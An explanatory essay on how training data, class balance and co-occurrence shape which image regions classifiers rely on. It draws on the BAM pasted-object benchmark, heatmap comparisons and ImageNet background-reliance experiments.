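# How training data determines which parts of an image a classifier relies on, and how class borders shape explanations

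## How a classifier comes to use one part of an image and not another

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed list of labels, or classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Developers train it by collecting many pictures that people have labelled and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for what a cat looks like. Anything in a picture that helps predict the label is a *cue*. A cat's ears are a cue, and so is a sofa if the cats in the training pictures usually lie on sofas. The sofa is a *spurious cue* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what "cat" means. A classifier that depends on sofas can score well on new pictures of the same kind but fail on a cat in a garden.

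Most of the well-known experiments on spurious cues used convolutional networks. According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different design, took over from 2021.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small block of adjustable numbers called weights. A 5 × 5 × 3 filter covers a patch of 25 pixels. The network multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network slides the filter over the whole image and repeats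 the sum at each position, which gives a 28 × 28 grid of responses called an activation map. Six filters give six maps, which are the input to the next layer of filters.

Two simpler operations come between the filter layers. One sets every negative response to zero (without it, the whole stack would amount to one weighted sum), and the other, pooling, shrinks the maps. A final fully connected layer then uses weighted sums of all the remaining responses to produce one raw score per class. Stanford's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores. Both training and several kinds of heatmap work by taking slopes of this function.

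Training sets the filter weights. Li and colleagues show that filters in the first layer usually come to match edges and colour contrasts. Filters in deeper layers usually come to match larger structures, such as eyes or letters. Nothing in the design separates an object from its surroundings, so in a photo of an animal, the same filter passes over the animal, the grass and the photographer's logo.

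### What training favours

The raw score for a class is its *logit*. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Krishna and Pratt's *Backpropagation* (2026) gives an example with three classes, whose logits are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The usual measure of error in training is cross-entropy, which UC Berkeley's *Softmax regression* defines as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the first class is the true one, the loss is −log 0.13, or about 2.04. If the network had given that class a probability of 0.87, the loss would have been 0.14.

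Gradient descent adjusts the weights. For each weight, the training program computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of labelled pictures, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many times.

A little arithmetic shows what follows for cues. Suppose that some unit late in the network outputs 1 when a certain cue is in the picture and 0 when it is not, and let *w* be the weight that connects this unit to the logit of class A. The slope of the total loss with respect to *w* is

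$$\sum_{\text{images with the cue}} (p_A - y_A),$$

where $p_A$ is the network's probability for A and $y_A$ is 1 if the label is A and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the number of A's the network expects among the pictures with the cue, minus the number there really are. Take 100 pictures of A and 100 of B, and a network that still gives each class one half. If the cue is in 60 of the A's and 20 of the B's, the slope is 40 − 60 = −20, so raising *w* lowers the loss and gradient descent raises it. If the cue is in 40 of each, the slope is zero and *w* stays put. The nature of the cue appears nowhere in the sum. An ear, a lawn and a watermark with the same counts give the same slope.

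The slope also shrinks once other cues have brought $p_A$ close to the labels. A cue that the network learns early can therefore leave little error for later cues to correct, so the order of learning matters as well as the counts.

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that minimising average error leads a predictor to use any feature that is informative on average, spurious or not. They also ran a test on artificial data with only two cues. One agreed with the label 75% of the time in every dataset, while the other agreed 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in a second, and only 10% in the test set. A small network trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9% on the test set, while a training method designed to keep only the steady cue scored 74.9%.

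### The log-odds of one class over another

It helps to know what a network would compute if training worked perfectly. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the standard result: at the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the softmax outputs equal the class probabilities in the training data, which are proportional to the likelihood of the image given the class times the frequency of the class. For two classes A and B and cues $c_1, \dots, c_n$, Bayes' theorem then gives

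$$\log\frac{P(A\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(B\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(c_k\mid A)}{P(c_k\mid B)}.$$

The derivation starts by dividing Bayes' formula for A by the one for B, which cancels the overall probability of the cues because it appears in both. If the cues are independent given the class (once the class is known, knowing one cue gives no further information about another), the joint likelihood splits into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The left-hand side is also the logit of A minus the logit of B, because the softmax total cancels. Eastwood and colleagues prove an equivalent identity for two cues.

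*Class balance*, the share of training images in each class, changes the first term on the right. *Co-occurrence*, the tendency of two things to appear in the same image more often than by chance, changes the terms in the sum. In a dataset used in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), dining tables appear in 76% of the images with forks but in only about 10% of all images. If forks are rare overall, a table in the picture multiplies the odds of "fork" by seven or eight. An object that is equally common in both classes contributes log 1, which is zero, however often it appears. When a cue is absent, its term uses the same ratio computed for its absence.

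The formula explains the 9.9% above. With the two training sets pooled in equal parts, the changeable cue is right 82.5% of the time and carries more weight than the steady one. An ideal classifier for that training data would therefore follow the changeable cue whenever the two disagree, and would be right on 10% of the test images.

The *class border*, or decision boundary, is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives two classes the same top score. In the formula, it is where the terms add up to zero. Near the border, a small change in one term is enough to change an image's label, as when snow causes a husky to be labeled "wolf". Far from the border, the same cue can add just as much to the log-odds, but removing it doesn't change the label. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that plotting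 the border would completely explain a classifier with low-dimensional inputs, but is practically impossible for high-dimensional data such as photographs, which is why most explanations deal with one image at a time.

A trained network only approximates all this, including the class-frequency term. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) shows on a toy dataset with an imbalance of 100 to 1 that the learned border is in the wrong place for balanced test data. The standard correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit. On a 100-class photograph benchmark where the largest class had 200 times as many pictures as the smallest, this raised accuracy on balanced test data from 43.4% to 48.7%. Subtracting a class frequency estimated from the network's own outputs instead raised it to 49.6%. The network favoured the big classes more than their counts implied,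 and the rest less.

The assumption that cues are independent given the class is more likely to fail. Plates and tables often appear together whether or not there is a fork, so adding a separate term for each counts some of the evidence twice. If the label depends on whether two cues match, it can also be impossible to predict from either cue alone but easy to predict from both.

Small classes cause a different problem. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is unrelated to the class and appears in half of all pictures. The chance that the *n* pictures of a small class either all have it or all lack it is $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 for one picture and 1/16 for five. An image has many such features, so when a class has few pictures, some features will look perfectly predictive by chance. So class balance can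 make the network's estimates of the likelihood ratios less accurate, even though it doesn't change the true ratios. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that class imbalance raised the weight on an unintended feature even in a simple linear classifier.

Equal class sizes do not prevent reliance on a spurious cue either. Hackstein and Bender kept one class of tissue images at 100 images and varied the size of the other. The cue appeared in 90% of the first class and 10% of the second. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue was lowest when the classes were the same size, rose as the second class grew, and fell again when it was 30 times as large as the first.

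### Present, represented, relied on

People often confuse three facts about a cue, each of which needs different evidence: that it is present in the data, that the network represents it somewhere in its internal activations, and that the network's decision relies on it.

The presence of a cue in an image does not show that a classifier uses it. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20 × 20 pixel square of seemingly blank background from every photograph in Yale Faces B, a set of face photographs, and trained a convolutional network on the squares alone. The network identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance. The background therefore contains a cue that people cannot see, and a network can learn it when it has nothing else to learn from.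 A network trained on the whole photographs may not use this cue, because the faces may already provide all the information it needs.

The usual test for representation is a probe, a small separate model that tries to recover the cue from the network's activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a probe can recover information that plays no part in the behaviour, and recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes as expected. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines three separate properties. A representation *encodes* a property if the two share statistical information. The property is *decodable* if a readout from a stated family recovers it within a stated error. The classifier *uses* the property if intervening to change it changes the distribution of the classifier's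 outputs. An encoded property may not be fully decodable. For example, a representation that keeps only the square of a number shares information with the number, but no readout can recover its sign. A decodable property may also go unused, because the classifier's output may depend on something else.

The information a probe can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into squares and represent each square as a list of numbers called a token. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered objects, but replacing those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

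### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is how much a classifier's output or accuracy changes when someone removes, hides or swaps a cue. The most direct way to measure it is to cover a region of the image and run the network again. But the region has to be filled with something, such as flat grey, a blur, noise or generated content. A grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may cause part of the change.

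Swapping one cue for another avoids leaving a hole in the image. An experimenter pastes an object onto the background of another class, or gives the shape of one animal the surface texture of another, and records which label the classifier predicts. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that this kind of test shows which cue dominates when two conflict, but does not directly show how much the network needs either one on an ordinary picture.

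To measure that second quantity, researchers suppress one type of feature across the whole image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, shuffled square pieces of the picture to break up shape, blurred it to remove texture, or turned it grey to remove colour, and measured how much accuracy remained. Jiang and colleagues object that a drop in accuracy depends on how much information the distortion destroys as well as on how much the network relies on the feature. If shuffling destroys more of what distinguishes the classes than blurring does, accuracy will fall further under shuffling even for a network that relies on shape and texture equally. When they compared distortions that did similar damage, by their own index of how separable the classes remained, they reached the opposite conclusion to Burgert's about convolutional networks.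 Their objection is serious and applies to any comparison between cues removed by different means.

A *heatmap* scores each pixel or region of a single image by its importance to a prediction. There are four main kinds of heatmap.

Gradient heatmaps show the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes the simplest version, which takes the largest absolute slope among the three colour channels. Such a map shows where a tiny change would move the score most, which may not be where removing part of the image would move it most.

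Grad-CAM weights each activation map in the last convolutional layer by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adds the maps together and enlarges the result to fit the image. The resulting heatmaps are easy to read but coarse, and Wagner and colleagues consider them poorly suited to fine detail or colour.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network until it is all divided among the pixels. At each layer, a fixed rule divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Different rules give different maps of the same prediction.

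Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the score changes. Some slide a grey square across the image, some hide random sets of regions and fit a simple model to the results, and others search for the smallest region whose removal changes the output. This search can produce a mask whose own artefacts, rather than the missing region, change the output, so Wagner and colleagues let a unit respond to the altered image only if it had also responded to the original.

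Ayyar and colleagues write that explanation methods only correlate inputs with outputs and draw no causal conclusions. That seems too sweeping for perturbation methods, since covering a region is a crude intervention, but it is a fair warning about the others. An experimenter has to alter the picture or the training data to check whether a heatmap reflects what a network learned.

### Two forms of the claim about data

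The claim that training data determines which cues a classifier relies on has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the pictures and labels determine the cues regardless of the network or how it is trained. In the weak form, the data determines which cues are worth using and how much each could help, while the architecture and training method select among them. Finding that a classifier's reliance changes when the same pictures are given different labels would support both forms. The strong form would be false if two networks trained on the same pictures and labels relied on different cues.

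There is already some evidence of that second kind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, kept the data the same and changed only the loss, adding a correction to the logits. This reduced the harm from spurious cues on several benchmarks. Burgert and colleagues found that a newer training recipe made the same convolutional architecture much less dependent on local shape. The strong form therefore looks doubtful, and the remaining question is how much the data determines the choice among cues.

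## The same pictures with two sets of labels

One way to isolate the effect of labels is to train two networks with the same architecture and starting weights on the same pictures, but with different labels. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, using a dataset called BAM. They mainly wanted to test heatmaps. Checking whether a heatmap is right requires knowing which part of the picture the network uses, so they designed pictures for which the labels would determine this in advance.

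*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which networks learned from photographs with captions written on them. Some of the captions were wrong. The paper reports that the networks used the picture of a cab more than its caption, however unreliable the captions were. For cucumbers, they sometimes used the picture and sometimes the caption. The experimenters could only find out which by testing the trained networks on photographs without captions.

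### Building the pictures

The objects in BAM come from COCO, which *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes as a collection of everyday scenes with common objects in their natural context, about 7.7 objects per picture. Yang and Kim cut out objects of ten classes, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, and pasted them into photographs from ten MiniPlaces scene classes, such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image, put it in a random place, and left out scene photographs that already contained an object from any of the ten classes. Every object class is paired with every scene class, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairings. That makes 100,000 images, 90% of them for training.

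Each picture has two correct labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Objects and scenes are paired evenly, so dogs appear in 10% of the bamboo forests and 10% of the bedrooms. The dog therefore doesn't change the log-odds of one scene over another, nor does the bamboo change the log-odds of one object over another. A cue that all classes share equally doesn't help tell them apart, however large or conspicuous it is. Yang and Kim compare the pasted object to a grey square stuck on every training picture, which should matter less to a classifier than whatever it covers.

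### One set of images, two networks

Both networks used ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yang and Kim then trained all the layers further on BAM, using the object labels for the object network and the scene labels for the scene network. The test pictures came in three versions: the full composite, the original scene without the object, and the object on plain grey.

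| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, chance is 10%. The two falls to chance are the least informative figures in the table about the networks, though they are the most striking. The object labels are spread evenly over the scenes, so any classifier that can use only the scene will name the right object about one time in ten, however it was trained. The falls are useful as a check on the dataset, because they suggest that the scene photographs contain no hidden trace that identifies the object, unlike the blank squares of background that identified people in Yale Faces B.

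The figures that did not fall are better evidence about reliance than those that did. Every picture in the scene network's training set contained an object, yet removing the objects raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, probably because they had been covering useful parts of the scenes. The network also became more confident on most of the pictures it classified correctly. The object network did slightly better on grey than on real scenes, which is some reassurance that the grey fill did not do much damage by itself.

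The labels therefore determined which part of the picture each network relied on. This fits both the strong and the weak form of the claim about training data, but it is an easy case. Each network had one cue that fully predicted the label and another that was uninformative, so the architecture and training method could have little effect on which cue it used.

An object network can represent the scene without using it to classify objects. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained their own networks on BAM, reaching 91% accuracy on scenes and 80% on objects. They then fitted linear probes to the activations. In the deep layers, the probes could recover the scene from both networks but the object only from the object network. Pretraining may explain the difference. The early layers, which kept their ImageNet weights, already separated the scenes very well but not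 the objects, so the object network started with information about scenes, and nothing in its training penalised it for keeping it.

They found a similar asymmetry with much simpler pictures of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. In a small network trained on orientation, a probe could recover the colour perfectly from every layer, although changing the colour moved the network's output by only 0.0011 on average. In a network trained on colour, probes for orientation did little better than chance.

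### A dog in one scene class, then in ten

In their second experiment, Yang and Kim varied how well a dog's presence predicted the scene class. They trained ten scene networks. For the first, they pasted a dog into every picture of bamboo forest and into no other scene. For the second, two scene classes had dogs, and so on until all ten did. All but the last network had a *confounded training set*, in which a spurious cue is more frequent in one class than in another. According to *BAM*, the PyPI page for the accompanying code, the scene classes without dogs contained no added objects. Bamboo forest had dogs in all ten versions, so Yang and Kim measured accuracy on that class with and without the dog.

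| Scene classes with dogs | Bamboo forest with dog | Bamboo forest without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim correctly write that the drop generally decreases as dogs become more common, but it does so in a single step. It stays between 14 and 21 points up to six classes and vanishes from seven. The differences among the first six rows are probably due to chance, since each row represents one network and the code package lists only 100 bamboo forest pictures without dogs, so one percentage point may be a single picture. The rise from 81% to 93% is harder to attribute to chance, because the next three networks also stay at 93%.

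There might be a step because a dog's presence and its absence rule out different scene classes. Suppose that *k* of the ten classes have dogs, and that bamboo forest is always one of them. A dog in the picture rules out the 10 − *k* classes without dogs and leaves *k* candidates, so it becomes gradually weaker evidence for bamboo forest as *k* grows. A missing dog rules out every class that has dogs, including bamboo forest, so it counts against bamboo forest just as much when *k* is 9 as when *k* is 1. It stops mattering only when all ten classes have dogs, because the training pictures then give the network no contrast to learn from.

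The test removes the dog, so it measures the effect of the dog's absence, and there is no reason to expect the drop to shrink gradually as more classes have dogs. On this reasoning alone, though, the drop should last until nine classes have dogs, but it was gone when seven did.

The most likely explanation is that some scenes look more like a bamboo forest than others. A missing dog favours only the scene classes without dogs, and it can change the answer only if one of those classes already scored nearly as high as bamboo forest. Once all the scenes that resemble a bamboo forest have dogs too, the classifier can rule out the remaining classes from the scenery alone. The dog then does little to reduce the training loss, so gradient descent puts little weight on it. A single sharp step would mean that one lookalike class accounts for most of the mistakes and that it was the seventh to receive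 dogs. Yang and Kim do not report which wrong labels the pictures received, so this is a guess. Adding dogs to the classes in a different order would be an easy test, since it should move the step.

Losing the dog also lowered accuracy more than having it raised accuracy. Judging by the last four networks, scenery alone gives about 93% accuracy. The first six networks were about 96% accurate with the dog and about 78% accurate without it.

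Accuracy without the dog also stayed notably high. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a perfect cue, and a network that relied on it alone would have scored close to zero once the dog was removed. The network still scored 78%, so it must have relied mostly on the scenery. The log-odds formula cannot predict this, because the training set contains no pictures of unmistakable bamboo without a dog. In such a picture, the missing dog rules out "bamboo forest" and the bamboo rules out every other scene, so the training frequencies do not determine which cue the network should follow. Something else must, perhaps the pretrained filters or the order in which the network learned the two cues. This leaves a gap in the strong form of the claim about data but does not refute it, because Yang and Kim did not train a second architecture for comparison.

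### Which heatmaps separate the two networks

The two networks from the first experiment give a simple test for heatmaps. The object decides the answer in one network and is useless in the other, so a heatmap of the object network should give the object a higher score. Yang and Kim scale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, average it over the object's pixels, and average again over all correctly classified pictures. If $G$ is the result, the model contrast score is

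$$\text{MCS} = G(\text{object network}) - G(\text{scene network}).$$

Taking the difference keeps a method that scores every pixel zero from passing. Such a method would pass if the test only checked whether the scene network's heatmaps gave the object a low score.

The comparison covered Grad-CAM, plain gradient maps, several variants of gradient maps, and TCAV. Among the variants, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backward through the network. TCAV scores a concept, such as "dog", instead of producing a heatmap. It uses example pictures to find a direction in the network's activations that stands for the concept, and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the class score.

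TCAV had the highest contrast score, Grad-CAM was a close second, and SmoothGrad was third. TCAV and Grad-CAM also followed the accuracy drops in the dog series most closely. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed across the series and still showed the dog's outline even when all ten classes had dogs.

Yang and Kim added two measures that need only one network. The input dependence rate is the percentage of pictures in which the pasted object gets a lower score than the piece of scene it covers, as it should in the scene network. Random regions give about 50%. For the input independence rate, they took a patch that looked like a dog and adjusted its pixels until adding it barely changed the logits. They counted how often the heatmap's score for that region changed by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on both measures. Most of the other methods gave the patch much higher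 scores in over 80% of the pictures, even though it had almost no effect on the output. But plain gradients had a low contrast score, so the best method depends on what the user needs.

Later work casts doubt on TCAV's first place. Schrouff and colleagues recomputed its contrast scores many times with resampled example pictures. The ideal value is 0.5, because an irrelevant concept should raise the class score about half the time. In the last layer of ResNet50, the score for "dog" had a median of 1.00 and a 95% interval from 0 to 1. TCAV counts only the direction of each change, so an irrelevant concept can score near 0 or 1 if its effect, however small, happens to point the same way in nearly every picture. Their own version also measures the size of the effect, and it gave 0.75 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.79. Its scale is different, so 0.5 is not the target there. *Explaining Explainability*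 (2024) also shows that TCAV scores can be inconsistent across layers.

Grad-CAM's result looks more robust. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, added more objects and scenes to BAM and modified the contrast score. They found that no method was best on every measure, but Grad-CAM and RISE, which hides random regions of the picture, did fairly well on most. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may come from the layer it uses. When *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) compared methods at the same layers, some of the apparent differences between them effectively vanished.

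BAM shows only that the object matters more to one network than to the other. It cannot provide the correct heatmap for any one picture, so *XAI-Units* (2025) lists it as a benchmark without ground truth.

### From pasted pictures to photographs

A dog pasted into a bamboo forest has a cut edge and the wrong lighting, casts no shadow, and may be the wrong size. This matters little in the first experiment, where every picture has a pasted object, but more in the dog series, where the scene classes without dogs had nothing pasted into them. The networks may have been responding partly to the cut edge and not to the dog. Testing them on bamboo forests with a pasted backpack would help to separate the two. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial structures inserted into images can make heatmap methods look better than they are, and conspicuous pasted objects may have the same effect.

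Still, what networks learn from pasted pictures can help them with real ones. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) describes training networks to find and outline objects in pictures made by copying objects at random from one COCO picture to another. By its estimate, 46.8% of the copies moved an object from indoors to outdoors or the reverse, but results on COCO improved for every class except hair driers.

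The even pairing is a more serious limit. In ordinary photographs, dogs appear on lawns more often than in bowling alleys, so the scene is a useful but imperfect cue for the object. In BAM's first experiment, the scene is no help in identifying the object, so the experiment cannot show how much a network would rely on a scene that helps somewhat. Yang and Kim do not claim that their heatmap results will apply to real photographs. They present BAM as an easier test because a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) supports this caution, reporting that results for heatmap methods on one dataset do not necessarily generalise to another.

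*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers a small parallel from natural photographs. It examines which pixels of a training picture influence a network's prediction for a test picture. In one training photograph of a person and a dog, the person's region had the most influence on the prediction for a test picture labelled "person", and the dog's region had the most for one labelled "dog". This is an illustration and not a controlled experiment, but neither the person nor the dog had been pasted into the photograph.

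Later researchers have used the design in two opposite ways. Some break the even pairing on purpose. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network then told skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. The background alone was enough for the network, though it may also have used the animals when they were present.

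The heatmaps in that experiment did emphasise the backgrounds, but people were unsure what to make of them. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a classifier for sale. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heatmap, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier. The researchers also knew which cue to look for, because they had planted it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that such methods seem to work poorly when nobody suspects the cue beforehand.

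*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeats the idea with cats in bedrooms and planes on coasts. One heatmap method marked the blue sky behind a plane, while another marked both the sky and the plane. The paper rates the first method higher, but this is correct only if the network does not use the planes. The network may well use both cues when both predict the label.

Other researchers use the same backgrounds for every class, so that only the object indicates the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and tested their networks on backgrounds absent from training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so any heatmap that marks the background is wrong. The researchers point out that this reasoning fails for ImageNet, where some birds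 may appear only in front of trees, so a heatmap that marks the trees could be correct.

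## ImageNet photographs: backgrounds, companion objects and colour

Yang and Kim paired objects with scenes evenly, so neither was a clue to the other. Ordinary photographs do not have this balance. In ImageNet, the collection that most of the networks in this section were trained on, hockey pucks often appear with hockey players. By the log-odds formula, any surrounding that is more common with one class than with another is a useful cue, but the formula does not predict how much a real network will rely on that cue when the object is clearly visible.

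### Taking photographs apart

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this with a dataset called ImageNet-9. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). Each broad class had 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. Every picture came with a rectangle marking the object. The program GrabCut traced the object's outline, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

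They then made new versions of the pictures. One kept only the background and covered the rectangle around the object with copies of a strip from the same photograph. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network, which might have learned to put an insect in the gap in a flower. Three others pasted the object onto a background from another photograph, which came from the same class, a random class, or always the next class on the list.

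The table gives the accuracy of a 50-layer convolutional network, in per cent, after training on different versions. Chance is 11.1%.

| Training pictures | Ordinary photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Next-class background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary, about four times as many | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
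| Same-class background | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random-class background | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class background | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs classified 40.5% of images correctly when a rectangle covered the object and left only the background visible. Part of this score may come from the rectangle, because its size is a clue to the kind of object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored 22.6% on these images, although it could not have learned anything about backgrounds from its training data.

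The table's best measure of how much a network relies on the background is the difference in accuracy between pictures with same-class and random-class backgrounds. Both kinds of picture have cut edges, so they differ mainly in whether the background fits the label. Switching from same-class to random-class backgrounds lowered accuracy by 20.2 points for the first network and 14.3 points for the network with more training pictures. Comparing random-class backgrounds with untouched photographs would exaggerate the effect, because pasting in even a same-class background lowered the first network's accuracy by 12 points.

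Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, which it got right when whole but wrong with a random background. Some of those errors must have come from the pasting, so 35% is probably too high. Their most quoted figure, 87.5%, is the share of objects for which a search found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. That is a worst case, and in unaltered photographs the background misled the network only about 3% of the time.

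### Changing what the background predicts

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about the effect of training data. A network trained with random backgrounds in every class scored between 71% and 73% whatever was behind the object, and little better than chance on backgrounds alone. The slope formula predicts this for a cue that is equally common in every class.

When every object in the training pictures had a background from the next class on the list, accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 8.2%, which is below chance. A bird's background now predicted whichever class came before "bird" on the list. Only the pairing of backgrounds with labels had changed, and the network evidently learned the new pairing, so it counted the same trees and ponds as evidence for a different label.

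Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. A network trained on same-class backgrounds, which could still use the background, scored 75.0%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on cut-and-paste pictures, and about two points from giving up the background. If so, many of the pictures that a network misclassifies without their background need it only because the network learned to use it.

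### More accurate classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested five networks that had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The least accurate on ImageNet (67.9%) scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 points when the background changed from same-class to random. The most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone but lost only 7.8 points. A network can classify backgrounds better yet depend on them less if it also extracts more evidence from the object, because the background then makes up a smaller share of the total evidence.

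The training data mattered here too. The same 50-layer architecture lost 6.0 points when trained on the full ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons but leave the question open. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes hardly changed it.

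Models newer than convolutional networks also rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the backgrounds least similar to the object's own class than on the most similar ones. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models picked the exact class out of ImageNet's 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time.

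Bersch and colleagues define similarity using classifiers' own weights. The last layer of a network computes the logit of class *i* from a list of weights $u_i$, and the distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_j),$$

which they average over ten networks after rescaling. A short calculation suggests why accuracy should fall with this distance. Suppose all the weight lists have length one, and a background from class *j* adds an amount *a* to the activations in the direction of $u_j$. It raises the logit of *j* by *a* and the logit of the object's class *i* by $a\cos(u_i,u_j)$, so the log-odds shift towards *j* by $aD_{ij}$. Some of the decline may therefore be built into the measure. Distances from separately trained networks gave the same decline, but distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. So the result is about classes that look alike to classifiers,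 and may not hold for similarity of meaning in general. There were exceptions as well: some backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings than nature scenes, gave higher accuracy to less similar objects.

In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues also checked which class each small square of the picture supported. In some of the errors, many squares still supported the right object. A rule that sometimes switched to the second-ranked class corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. They tuned the rule on the same pictures, so it may work less well on others. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, few squares supported the right object.

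Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle from COCO onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the most harmful pairing of objects with backgrounds. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the harmful one. The classifiers weakest on ImageNet lost the most accuracy, as in the earlier results. Five classifiers with extra training data also lost less than those trained only on ImageNet.

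The worst combination was an airplane on a building, which lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with the same airplanes on plain grey. Buildings do appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, but the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the share may differ. The log-odds also depend on how often buildings appear with other classes. If buses and trucks appear in front of buildings even more often than airplanes do, a building counts against "airplane" even when many airplane photographs contain one. Clouds and sky gave slightly lower accuracy than grey, so a typical background did not help.

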